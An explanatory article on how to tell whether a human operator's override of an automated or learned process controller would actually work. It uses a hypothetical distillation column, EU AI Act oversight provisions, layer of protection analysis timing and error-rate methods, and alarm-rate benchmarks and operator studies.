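# Telling effective human override from nominal override of autonomous controllers

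## What it means for an operator to have real authority over a controller

Human override is the power of a person to countermand an automated controller. Chemical plants, aircraft, road vehicles and buildings all contain controllers with an override, usually a button, a manual mode or a line in the operating rules, and designers now add overrides to controllers that learned their behaviour from data. Some of these overrides exist only on paper. Whether an operator can actually countermand the controller depends on the people, equipment and time available when something goes wrong, so an inspector cannot tell by looking at the button.

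A hypothetical chemical plant has one distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom. The lighter component rises as vapour and condenses at the top, and some of the condensed liquid, called reflux, runs back down the column and purifies the rising vapour. Two valves mainly control the column; one admits the steam and the other sets the amount of reflux. A learned control policy, a rule for choosing control actions that engineers trained rather than wrote by hand, sets both valves. The operator's screen has a button that switches the policy off and returns the column to fallback control, the conventional control that ran it before. The plant's rules allow the operator to press the button at any time.

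### The control room

The operator sits in a control room, often well away from the column, and works through the distributed control system (DCS), a computer system that collects the plant's measurements, displays them and sends commands to the valves. The DCS mostly runs simple feedback loops. Each loop measures one quantity, compares it with a target and moves one valve to reduce the difference, much as a thermostat controls a heater. The column's fallback control is a pair of these loops. One holds a temperature near the bottom by moving the steam valve, and the other holds a temperature near the top by moving the reflux valve. The loops interfere with each other, since extra steam also warms the top, and neither reacts until a temperature has changed.

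Many plants therefore run advanced process control (APC) above the loops. This software adjusts many settings together, usually by using a model to predict the plant's response. Engineers typically fit the model to tests on the plant, and they can read from it roughly how far the top temperature will rise for a given increase in steam. A learned policy does a similar job, but it is a function, often a neural network, trained on plant records or in a simulator to turn the latest measurements into valve positions. It may run the column closer to its limits than the loops could, but an operator who wants to know why the steam valve has just opened can't read the reason from it.

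An alarm uses a sound and a message to call for the operator's action when a measurement crosses a limit. If the pressure reaches a higher limit, a safety trip cuts off the steam automatically, using separate equipment. Operators contribute to safety mostly between the alarm and the trip. Because no human acts in a trip, it is not an override, and even ten safe trips of a column are no evidence that the button works.

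### Three forms of override, and two conditions it can be in

The button is an override that stops the controller. The operator can also replace some of the controller's output, for instance by switching the steam valve to manual and setting it to 40 per cent while the policy continues to set the reflux. Or the operator can restrict the policy, for instance by forbidding it to open the steam valve beyond 60 per cent. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, makes nearly the same distinctions for real-time control, where a user can interrupt the process, take over its detailed steering, or change its data, thresholds or rules for a while. Herrmann wants every intervention to end automatically after a set time or event, so that nobody can forget to switch back. The 60 per cent limit has no expiry. If an operator sets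 it overnight and tells no one, the next shift will see that the policy is switched on but won't know that it is restricted.

An override is effective if operators can and do carry it out in time, when it is needed, with the intended result. It is nominal if it exists in a rule, a manual or a button but would not work, or would not be used, when needed. The same button can be effective against one danger and nominal against another, so it makes little sense to call it effective without naming the danger. It may be fully effective against an impurity that builds up over six hours but worthless against a pressure surge that lasts ninety seconds, because ninety seconds may be too short to act, however operators behave.

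Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe nominal override in systems that include a person to tick a box but were not built to enable or respect that person's judgement. The result is a "veneer" of human oversight over an automated process. They ask for deliberate design and a substantive argument that the system as built gives the human control, but they do not conclude that a human in the loop is useless. Whoever relies on the override therefore has to show that it works.

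### The links of an override

Suppose the thermometer near the bottom of the column starts to read low. The policy responds by opening the steam valve, the column boils too hard and the pressure climbs. For an override to succeed, the operator has to notice, diagnose, decide and act, and then the plant has to respond. Any of these steps can fail even if the override button works.

To override the controller, the operator first has to notice the fault. The policy keeps bringing the false reading back to its target, so the temperature on the screen looks normal. The only visible sign is the steam valve creeping open. No alarm monitors the valve's position, and an operator who has seen the policy run well for a year is unlikely to be watching it. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos et al., 2025), a review of twelve articles on automation in safety-critical industries,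 describes an "automation conundrum" in which people watch automation less closely and become less able to step in as it becomes more reliable.

When a pressure alarm finally sounds, the operator has to diagnose the cause. The operator spends eight minutes investigating a loss of cooling water to the condenser at the top, a more familiar fault that also raises pressure. The wide-open steam valve does not prove that the controller is at fault, because a policy that was working properly would also open it if colder liquid were entering the column.

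An operator who suspects the controller's policy is wrong still has to decide whether to override it, perhaps knowing that the last colleague who did so spoiled a shift's product and had to account for it in writing. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that a duty to explain oneself may sharpen attention, but may also lead people who doubt they could justify an override to leave the system's output alone.

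*Act.* The button sits two screens down and needs a supervisor's password, and the supervisor is outside looking at a pump.

*The plant responds.* The operator presses the button and the policy switches off at once. The fallback loop takes over the steam valve, but it reads the same faulty thermometer and holds the valve open. The log records a successful override while the pressure keeps rising. The operator needed a different form of override, replacing the output by closing the valve by hand, but could not have known that from the button.

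A technician who tested the button on a quiet afternoon would have passed it in all five cases.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks oversight into a similar loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, but divides monitoring more finely. Information has to be available, and people have to detect it and interpret it correctly. On the column, this separates two failures that look alike. The operator did not detect the position of the steam valve even though it was available, and an extra alarm might fix that. The true temperature was not available to anyone, so only a second thermometer would help. The paper also lists two preconditions for intervention. The overseer must be capable of acting, which includes permission, skill, willingness and coordination with others, and the action must be feasible in the situation, given its effort and cost.

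### Judging the overseer, or judging the harm

How much of this must hold before anyone may call the oversight effective? Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions are met:

- **Causal power:** the person can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world.
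- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on any available course of action and follow through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their proper weight.

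The first condition excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a dead stop button or a workplace that disregards the human's actions by default. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, like halting a whole production line. The condition also excludes the column's subtler failure, because it requires the operator's power to be connected to the risk. A button that switches off the policy but leaves the steam on gives the operator no power over the pressure.

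On their account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This is uncomfortable for accident inquiries because it implies that an operator who could not have known about the thermometer was neither an effective overseer nor responsible for the outcome, regardless of the job description. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same arrangement, in which people are given responsibility for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

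The account is conceptual. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues expressly set aside the question of how much is enough in a given setting. They also note that working out which practical factors support which condition will take considerable empirical research.

Gaube and colleagues use a working definition of human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene where necessary. They measure its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is closer to what a plant's neighbours care about. An operator who prevents no harm is ineffective by this measure, even with excellent knowledge and intentions.

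Reduced harm is also much harder to observe. If the column runs for three years without a dangerous release, the operator may have been vigilant, the policy may never have erred, or the trip may have caught every excursion, and the harm record looks the same in each case. Measuring the reduction requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the operator, and serious accidents are too rare for one plant to make that comparison by waiting. By contrast, an auditor can examine many of the four conditions on an uneventful day by checking what the screens show, who holds the password and what happened to the last person who pressed the button, though passing such an audit does not prove that the override will work. It is sensible to treat reduced harm as the goal and the conditions, checked one by one, as most of the evidence anyone will have.

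### What the law requires, and what regulators doubt

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply such systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output (paragraph 4(d)). Overseers must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state (paragraph 4(e)). Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

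Halting the policy on a distillation column is easy, but the column is still full of boiling liquid, and whether it is in a safe state depends on the fallback loops, their thermometers and the valves. Sterz and colleagues read the two provisions as requiring causal power and self-control, and find little in the Article that corresponds to fitting intentions. They also regard paragraph 4 as a loose collection of items, some as concrete as a stop button and others very vague, which gives courts little help in deciding whether oversight was effective in a particular case.

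These duties do not yet apply because an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products.

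Article 14's requirements may never apply to the column. Annex III includes critical infrastructure, but McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, reports that this category covers only safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and excludes systems that merely optimise performance. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, from another firm, notes a broader test under which a system also counts as a safety component if its malfunction would endanger health, safety or property. That test would not bring in a chemical column on its own, since the column supplies none of the listed services, although the separate rules for regulated products might. Article 14 is more useful here as a statement of what legislators expect of an override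 than as a rule the plant must obey.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists over-optimistic assumptions about human oversight. Two of these concern override directly. The first is that operators have the authority to decide, but the EDPS observes that they may hold back for fear of the consequences if the system later proves right. The second is that operators have appropriate mechanisms for overriding the system, but the EDPS points to unclear or unresponsive interfaces and to systems configured to favour automation over manual input.

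Its Polish example shows both failures together. Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Unlike control room operators, advisers do not have to manage rising pressure or the risk of a trip. But control room managers could also discourage overrides, and inspecting the software would not reveal this.

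### Overriding a controller that was right

Operators can also err by overriding a controller when it is working correctly. Sterz and colleagues note that people with too little trust in a system, or too much confidence in themselves, override accurate outputs. On the column, the policy might open the steam valve in response to approaching colder liquid, before either temperature has moved. An operator who sees the valve open but not the reason presses the button, the fallback loops react late, and the plant makes unsaleable product for two hours. If the column had needed that steam to stay stable, the override itself would have been hazardous.

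Gaube and colleagues call their most demanding grade of effectiveness synergy. It requires people to override erroneous outputs and leave sound ones alone, to the point where human and machine together do better than either would separately. Measuring it requires both the catch rate, which is the share of a controller's errors that the operator detects and overrides, and the false override rate, which is the share of its sound actions that the operator overrides. An operator who overrode every action would have a perfect catch rate but would also override every sound action. A count of overrides gives neither rate, and a count of zero could mean either that the policy is very good or that the operator has given up.

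## Calculating whether an operator can act in time

Before a new controller goes into service, an engineer can calculate whether operators would have time to override it. The calculation doesn't require a record of past overrides or a study of how operators behave. Process safety engineers already make a similar calculation for alarms when they decide whether a plant may count an operator's response as a safeguard.

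They usually do this within layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified method of risk assessment that works in powers of ten. The analyst estimates how often a dangerous fault will start, then multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the safeguard fails when needed. Suppose the column's condenser loses its cooling water once in ten years. If the operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, and the automatic trip fails one time in a hundred, the column will reach a dangerous pressure about once in 10,000 years. If the operator's response is worthless, the true figure is about once in 1,000 years. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* (2013), a conference paper, notes that the credit an analyst gives to the alarm affects how reliable the trip has to be, so overrating the operators may lead a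 plant to install a trip that is not reliable enough.

### What a human response has to satisfy

In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) set out when an analyst may count a human response as a protection layer. They draw on guidelines from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. The response must be independent of the cause, capable of preventing the harm, maintained, validated and audited.

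An operator's response is independent if it shares no failure with the fault that started the upset or with any other safeguard. An operator whose own mistake caused the upset gets no credit for correcting it, because the fatigue or bad instructions behind the mistake are probably still present. The column's override button is not independent when the thermometer is faulty, because the fallback loop relies on the same thermometer. Closing the valve by hand could qualify if a separate pressure gauge raises the alarm.

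An operator's capability includes strength as well as speed. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011), an earlier paper from the same consultancy, mentions manual valves that take several operators more than an hour to close.

The remaining conditions require the plant to write a troubleshooting guide for the response and train every operator who might have to carry it out, including those who cover for illness and holidays. The plant also needs evidence that these operators succeed often enough, which auditors typically check after one year and every five years after that. Bridges and colleagues reject the belief, held by some companies, that a procedure and a training programme are enough to claim a PFD of 0.1. An operating rule that only lets the operator press the button at any time meets none of these conditions.

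### The time test

The process safety time runs from the start of a dangerous deviation to the harmful event if nobody acts. The operator has less time than that, because the alarm sounds only when the measurement reaches its limit, and at some point before the event it becomes too late to act. The maximum allowable response time (MART) is the time between those two points. Bridges and colleagues usually want it to be at most half the process safety time. The MART depends on how fast the process moves, and engineers should calculate it without regard to how fast they hope the operator will respond.

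The test itself is a sum:

detection time + decision time + response time ≤ MART

Detection time runs from when the measurement crosses its limit to when somebody notices. Where no alarm exists, it depends on how often people look. If operators would find the problem only on rounds every four hours, the analyst has to count at least four hours. Slow detection can make an override fail even when the danger develops slowly. If an impurity in the column took six hours to become dangerous, the half rule would leave a MART of three hours, and an operator who relied on a laboratory sample every four hours could find the impurity only after that time had passed.

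Analysts' own estimates of decision time varied widely, so Bridges and colleagues use fixed values. They allot 5 minutes where the cue is unambiguous, the process is simple and the operator needs little or no diagnosis, and 10 minutes where the unit is complex and the operator has to work out the cause. Both figures assume a continuously staffed control room and a troubleshooting guide. Bridges and colleagues give no credit for a response that requires the operator to diagnose a novel fault, however much time is available.

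Response time is the time it takes to carry out the chosen action. At least two senior operators and a senior process engineer estimate it together, assuming the diagnosis is correct.

Suppose the column's cooling water starts to fail and the pressure rises. The operator takes 4 minutes to notice the pressure alarm, 10 to decide to shut off the steam, and 5 to close the steam valve by hand and confirm that the pressure is falling, for a total of 19 minutes. If the MART is 20 minutes, the response is within the limit by 1 minute, and the half rule requires a process safety time of at least 40 minutes.

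Bridges and colleagues also require a MART of more than 10 minutes if operators have to troubleshoot out in the plant, and more than 5 if they can do everything from the control room. A pressure surge that lasts ninety seconds is therefore too brief for any human override. The shortest decision time they allot would alone use up the 5 minutes. Bridges and Clark gave 20 minutes as the norm in 2011, though they noted that some organisations accepted 10 or even 5 for responses made entirely in a control room.

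The 10-minute decision time rests on old estimates for nuclear control rooms. Bridges and colleagues cite a 90 per cent chance of correct diagnosis with at least 10 minutes and 99 per cent with 40, and trace these figures to Sandia National Laboratories' 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. But in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, Boring and Blackman (2007) cite the same handbook for a 10 per cent chance of error at 20 minutes and 1 per cent at 30. By their figures, 10 minutes would not be enough for a 90 per cent chance of correct diagnosis.

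Even the more favourable figures assume good conditions. Bridges and Clark point out that the handbook's curve assumes no other alarms, at least yearly practice, and a control room where several operators can respond. Many chemical plants have fewer people at the controls. If an operator misdiagnoses the problem one time in ten, that alone accounts for the entire PFD of 0.1 and leaves no allowance for errors in carrying out the response.

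### When the controller hides the fault

The MART of 20 minutes depends on the pressure alarm sounding soon after the cooling begins to fail. A good controller can delay that alarm. If the cooling fails gradually, the policy responds to the first small rise in pressure by closing the steam valve slightly, and the pressure returns to normal. As the cooling gets worse, the policy closes the valve further, until the valve reaches the smallest opening the policy may use, which engineers call saturation. The pressure starts to climb only after that, when most of the cooling has gone.

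The pressure therefore climbs faster. Suppose the alarm limit is 1.2 bar below the point of no return. Without the policy's compensation, the alarm would have sounded while the loss of cooling was still small and the pressure was rising by 0.06 bar a minute, giving the operator 20 minutes to act. After the compensation saturates, the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a minute and the operator has only 12 minutes. The response still takes 19 minutes, so it comes too late.

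These numbers are invented, but any controller that compensates for a growing fault, learned or not, can use up the operator's time in this way. An engineer who calculated the MART with the controller switched off would get 20 minutes and pass the override. Applying the half rule would not reveal the mistake either. If the engineer counts from the first loss of cooling, compensation lengthens the process safety time while it shortens the MART, so the ratio between them looks better as the operator has less time to act. For faults that the controller can mask, the MART has to be calculated or simulated with the controller running.

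The plant could try to shorten the decision by having the troubleshooting guide tell the operator to shut off the steam whenever the pressure alarm sounds with the steam valve at its lower limit, whatever the cause. That removes most of the diagnosis and could justify allowing 5 minutes for the decision instead of 10, but the total would still be 14 minutes. An alarm on the valve's position would work better. If it sounded eight minutes before the pressure alarm, the operator would have 20 minutes again. But the policy will sometimes close the valve that far for good reasons, so this would also burden the operator with more alarms that need no override.

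### Estimating the chance of failure

An operator with enough time can still make a mistake. Bridges and colleagues accept a PFD of 0.1 without further calculation if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit criteria and instructions, can act without other people, and gets feedback on whether the action is working. The column's button doesn't qualify because it needs a supervisor's password, and therefore a second person.

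Otherwise the analyst calculates. The starting point is a baseline error rate of 0.0008, which Bridges and colleagues treat as the lowest possible. They label it "per year", but it has to be a chance per response if the result is to be a PFD. The analyst multiplies it by a practice factor and by a multiplier for each of ten human factors, including stress, procedures, fatigue and the quality of the displays. If N is the number of times a year that an operator practises the response, counting both drills and real alarms, then:

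practice factor = (250 / N)^0.6 + 0.4 × (N / 1000)^2

The second term is negligible unless N runs into the hundreds. For one practice a year, the first term is 250^0.6, or about 27.5, and the PFD is 0.0008 × 27.5 = 0.022. For one practice in ten years, N is 0.1, the first term rises to about 109 and the PFD to 0.087. For an operator who has never practised, N is zero and the formula gives no finite answer, so an override that nobody has used or rehearsed gets no credit.

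Those results assume that every other human factor has a multiplier of 1. A single worse factor has a large effect, as these values show. Any value above 0.1 receives no credit.

| Condition | Multiplier | PFD, practised once a year | PFD, practised once in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other factors good | 1 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| High stress | 2 | 0.044 | 0.17 |
| Fatigue from 12-hour days | 5 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
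| Right control is hard to find | 10 | 0.22 | 0.87 |

With yearly practice, the override keeps its credit until the other multipliers together exceed about 4.5. An ordinary 12-hour shift alone exceeds that limit. A button two screens down also exceeds it if the analyst rates the button as hard to find.

The calculation covers only the operator, but the sensor, alarm, display and valve can also fail. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* gives an example in which ordinary control hardware adds a PFD of 0.045, or 0.024 if the plant uses safety-rated equipment. Adding 0.045 to the operator's 0.022 gives about 0.07, which still earns credit. If the operator's PFD is 0.087, the total is about 0.13, which is too high for credit, and even safety-rated equipment leaves it just above 0.1. The same paper recommends a PFD of at least 0.5 where the plant has not shown that its alarm system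 performs acceptably, since alarm load strongly affects whether operators respond.

### How much the numbers are worth

The two decimal places suggest too much precision. Bridges and colleagues adapted most of their multipliers from SPAR-H, a method for estimating human error in nuclear plants. Boring and Blackman traced the origins of the SPAR-H values and found that its developers had matched many of them to entries in the 1983 handbook, using expert judgement where the handbook had nothing suitable. The multipliers for favourable conditions have no direct link to data. Boring and Blackman also warn that the factors' effects may not be independent or combine by multiplication, and that the method does not guarantee valid estimates.

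The consultancy has also changed its own formula, which adds to the doubt. Bridges and Clark wrote in 2011 that SPAR-H's multipliers were typically larger than their own, which they had adjusted to keep the result between 0.01 and 0.2. They applied a practice factor of (12 / N)^0.25 to a baseline of 0.01, so going from yearly practice to one practice in ten years raised the PFD by a factor of about 1.8. The 2026 formula raises it by a factor of four, and Bridges and colleagues give no data or derivation for the new exponent. With other factors at 1, the two versions nearly agree for yearly practice, at 0.019 and 0.022, but for ten-yearly practice they give 0.033 and 0.087. They therefore differ most for plants that rarely rehearse their overrides, which are the plants that most need a reliable figure.

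The multipliers can also produce probabilities above 1. Bridges and colleagues mark some unfavourable values as normal for the process industry: 20 for procedures that are at most 75 per cent accurate, 2 for slight fatigue, and 3 for a coordinated response without rules for spoken communication. Multiplying 0.022 by all three gives 2.6. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with several bad factors, according to a training course from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and Bridges and Clark capped the result at 0.2. The 2026 version has neither a correction nor a cap. Applying it literally would mean giving no credit to almost every human response in an ordinary plant, yet operators at three plants passed every drill that Bridges and colleagues report.

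At the other end, 0.022 is probably too low. Bridges and colleagues themselves put the lowest observed error rate for diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm at about one in ten, or slightly better. LOPA also normally gives no credit for a failure probability below 0.1, so it's safer to read a calculated 0.022 as a pass than as a forecast of two failures in a hundred.

All three work for Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that advises plants on these analyses and holds the copyright in the method, so they have a commercial interest in human responses that need expert validation. However, *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, by Stack and Delanoy, describes a similar tool from Dow Chemical, which runs its own plants. An analyst using that tool applies the same kinds of time estimate and multiplier to decide, within about 15 minutes, whether a PFD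 of 0.1 is defensible. Some work of this kind also draws on data as well as judgement. One nuclear method published by the NRC uses diagnosis curves from simulator data, and the NRC has since compiled operational, simulator and experimental results, alongside expert estimates, as a basis for a newer method. But these data come largely from nuclear operations and do not show how a chemical plant's own operators would handle a learned policy.

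The most serious difficulty is that the method excludes novel faults, and better data would not change this. The method suits alarms with a known cause and a rehearsed response. A learned policy may fail in a way that nobody has seen before, since engineers can't read its reasons and so can't easily list its errors in advance. If an analyst allotted 10 minutes to the operator who mistook the faulty thermometer for a cooling failure, the analyst would be assuming a diagnosis that the guide did not contain.

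The NRC course describes a separate method, ATHEANA, for cases like this. Its premise is that when highly trained people with good procedures fail, it is usually because the situation is unfamiliar and their training does not apply, or because some other unusual circumstance misleads them, rather than at random. The examples include strong but incorrect evidence and other activity that masks the underlying problem. A controller compensating for a fault fits the second example. If this premise is right, a single PFD averaged across situations can hide large differences between them. The same operator might handle an ordinary loss of cooling almost every time but miss a faulty thermometer almost every time.

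Part of the difficulty disappears if the override depends on a symptom instead of a diagnosis. An instruction to close the steam valve whenever the pressure passes a certain value works for cooling failures, bad thermometers and errors in the policy that nobody has thought of, and the operator doesn't need to know which has occurred. The operator will sometimes override unnecessarily, when the policy would have brought the pressure down by itself. The instruction works only for errors that show up in a measurement the operator can trust, early enough to leave a sufficient MART.

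The calculation is still worth doing as a screen. It takes minutes and requires the plant to write down which danger the override is for, which alarm starts the clock and what exactly the operator will do. A pass cannot establish that an override is effective, because it shows only that the operator could succeed if the diagnosis is right and the assumptions hold. But a failure can be conclusive. If detection and response alone take longer than the MART, as they would in the ninety-second surge, training will not help and the plant needs an automatic trip or a slower process.

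Some other overrides that fail the calculation might still work in practice. In the hidden-fault case, detection and response take 9 of the 12 minutes, and the override fails only because the analyst must allow 10 minutes for the decision. Bridges and colleagues say that the decision normally takes less than a minute for the kinds of alarm a plant would rely on. An operator who recognised the saturated valve within three minutes would still save the column. The calculation does not rule this out, but the plant should not count on it without a timed test.

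## What alarm records reveal about an operator's capacity to respond

The 10 minutes allowed for a decision are based on the operator having only one alarm to think about, but dozens may arrive together during an upset. A plant can check how often this happens in its control system's log, which records every alarm. British sites with major hazards have a particular reason to check, because the safety regulator requires them to show that their alarm systems are properly designed and regularly reviewed, according to Embrey, who runs the consultancy Human Reliability Associates.

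### Joining alarms to actions

An alarm log lists timed events. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, defines the main ones. After an alarm activates, the operator acknowledges it with a key press, which stops the sound and the flashing. The alarm returns to normal when the measurement comes back inside the limit. Suppression keeps an active alarm from reaching the operator. Operators can suppress a nuisance alarm for a limited time, which engineers call shelving.

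None of these events is an override. An operator can acknowledge an alarm in four seconds while talking on the phone. The operator's commands, such as switching a valve to manual, are in a separate log, which an analyst has to join with the alarm records.

Suppose the column's pressure alarm activates at 02:14 on two different nights. Both times, the operator acknowledges it at 02:15 and it clears at 02:30, so the alarm logs are identical. On the first night, the operator also closes the steam valve by hand at 02:23, which is the response given in the troubleshooting guide. On the second night, the operator does nothing after acknowledging the alarm. To distinguish the two, the analyst searches the action log for the valve command within the maximum allowable response time (MART), which is 20 minutes from when the alarm activates.

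The first night is direct evidence of an override. The operator acted 9 minutes after the alarm, which the plant can compare with the 14 minutes the earlier calculation allowed for noticing and deciding. The second night shows only that somebody was at the console. The policy may have brought the pressure down by itself, in which case the operator was right to leave it alone. Or the operator may have radioed a colleague to close a valve outside, which would not appear in the action log.

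Joining the logs can mislead the analyst in two other ways. The policy and the operator move the same valve, so unless the analyst separates their commands, frequent adjustments by the policy will look like the work of an attentive operator. The joined record also omits the earliest overrides, because an operator who notices the drift and acts before the pressure reaches its limit prevents the alarm.

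Most plants measure alarms but not how operators respond to them. Dorgo, Tandari and colleagues (2021), in *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages*, reviewed ways of scoring alarm systems and found that most standards and guidelines concentrate on the number of alarms an operator receives, while only a small fraction consider what the operator does next. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) applied two statistical models to records of operators' behaviour and identified some measures that helped predict whether they would respond to an alarm correctly.

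### The benchmarks and what consoles actually receive

The usual benchmarks come from three documents. The oldest is EEMUA 191, a guide that an association of equipment users first published in 1999, now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The other two are the American standard ISA-18.2, ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), and its international counterpart IEC 62682, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). Agreement among the three is weaker support than agreement among independent sources would be, because both standards built on the EEMUA guide and the IEC adapted its text from ISA's.

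The IChemE Safety Centre compiled the benchmarks below from the IEC and ISA standards and the third edition of EEMUA's guide. The IEC made only minor technical changes to its standard in 2022. EEMUA's new edition still has tables for the average alarm rate, the alarm rate in a major upset and the mix of alarm priorities, and it sorts alarm systems into four states, from robust to overloaded.

| Measure, for one operator's console | Benchmark |
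|---|---|
| Average rate | About 1 alarm per ten minutes; above 2 is poor |
| Peak rate | At most 10 in any ten minutes; above 20 is poor |
| Alarm flood | Starts above 10 in ten minutes, ends below 5 |
| Time in flood | Less than 1 per cent |
| Priority mix | About 80 per cent low, 15 medium, 5 high |

With an average of one alarm every ten minutes, an operator has that long to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the measurement start to recover before the next alarm arrives.

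Real consoles are busier. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group, surveyed 37 consoles at its members' sites. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports a mean of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation from that survey, with a median of 1.77, and a figure of five from a study by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It also mentions monthly peaks averaging 31 to 50 alarms in ten minutes at 95 per cent of consoles, but does not make clear which of the two surveys found this.

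*Improved Process Performance Using “Best Practices” in Alarm Management* (Hewitt and Andow, 2009) is the consortium's own account and covers 90 months of data in total. Some sites met the target for the average alarm rate and kept to it. No console stayed below the flood threshold throughout, and 60 per cent received more than 100 alarms in ten minutes at least once. Plants that had reviewed their alarms more thoroughly did not have clearly lower peak rates. These plants belonged to a group devoted to the problem, so others may well do worse.

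An average alarm rate can hide floods. *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016) describes a console that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, slightly below the level at which its plant would take action. The rate was 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 the rest of the time. These figures imply that the console was in flood about 9 per cent of the time, more than nine times the benchmark. A good monthly average would not have helped an operator who needed to override the controller during a flood.

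Suppressing alarms can also lower the alarm rate. VanCamp points out that suppressing an alarm that has been active for days removes it from the count but leaves its cause in place. Anyone reading a low alarm rate should therefore also ask for the list of suppressed alarms.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

David Strobhar, a human factors engineer, told Automation World in *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) that EEMUA's benchmarks were generally consensus estimates rather than experimental results, and that ISA had essentially reused them. Strobhar belongs to the Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies, equipment vendors and academics, which paid Louisiana State University to test the benchmarks.

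*Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) describes the first study. Thirty-nine volunteers, who were engineering and construction management students according to Chemical Processing, ran a simulated liquid pipeline through ten scenarios. They faced each of five alarm rates (1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes) twice, once with the alarms listed by time and once with them grouped by priority. The researchers measured how quickly the volunteers acknowledged and responded to each alarm, and whether the response was correct.

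The students' response times did not differ at 1, 2, 5 and 10 alarms. At 20 they slowed significantly, and they put the urgent alarms first and neglected the others. Automation World reports that performance at that rate was about 40 per cent better when alarms were grouped by priority than when they were listed by time. But each run lasted only ten minutes, and a third of the alarms were high priority, a far larger share than in the benchmark mix.

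The second study, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), corrected both faults. It tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour runs at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes, with the benchmark mix of priorities. The operators took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. Their response times differed significantly between the 25 and 30 rates, and at 30 a queue of unanswered alarms began to form. They still dealt with high- and medium-priority alarms about as fast as before, again by spending less time on the rest. Grouping alarms by priority made no statistically significant difference this time, perhaps because urgent alarms were so much rarer.

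The queue forms because 30 alarms in ten minutes, at 26 seconds each, require 13 minutes of work. Even 15 alarms at 19 seconds each take nearly five minutes of every ten, and these operators had no other duties. In a real control room, they would also take calls, adjust the plant and fill in records.

The professionals also repeated part of the student experiment. At 10 alarms in ten minutes the two groups performed about equally, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. It would therefore be hard to tell an experienced operator from a beginner by observing them only on quiet days.

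### Whether the benchmarks are too strict

Strobhar and Craig Harvey, who administered the university's research, conclude in Chemical Processing that the EEMUA and ISA targets are conservative and that experienced operators could probably handle more alarms. Before the consortium's survey, some experienced engineers had complained that nobody could meet the targets. The survey found that some sites did meet the target for the average alarm rate, but its findings on alarm floods supported the complaint.

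The university's results also support a less generous reading. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015), a journal paper with the same title as Uhack's thesis, recommends at most one alarm a minute, or ten in ten minutes, which is the same as the existing peak limit.

The average target of one alarm every ten minutes is the better guide for judging an override, even though operators who need 26 seconds per alarm could answer more than that. The experiments measured the time to read an alarm and carry out a response, while the target allows time to find out whether the response worked. Overriding a controller is closer to responding and then checking the result. The simulated pipeline operators also never had to work out whether the controller itself was wrong, as the operator with the faulty thermometer did.

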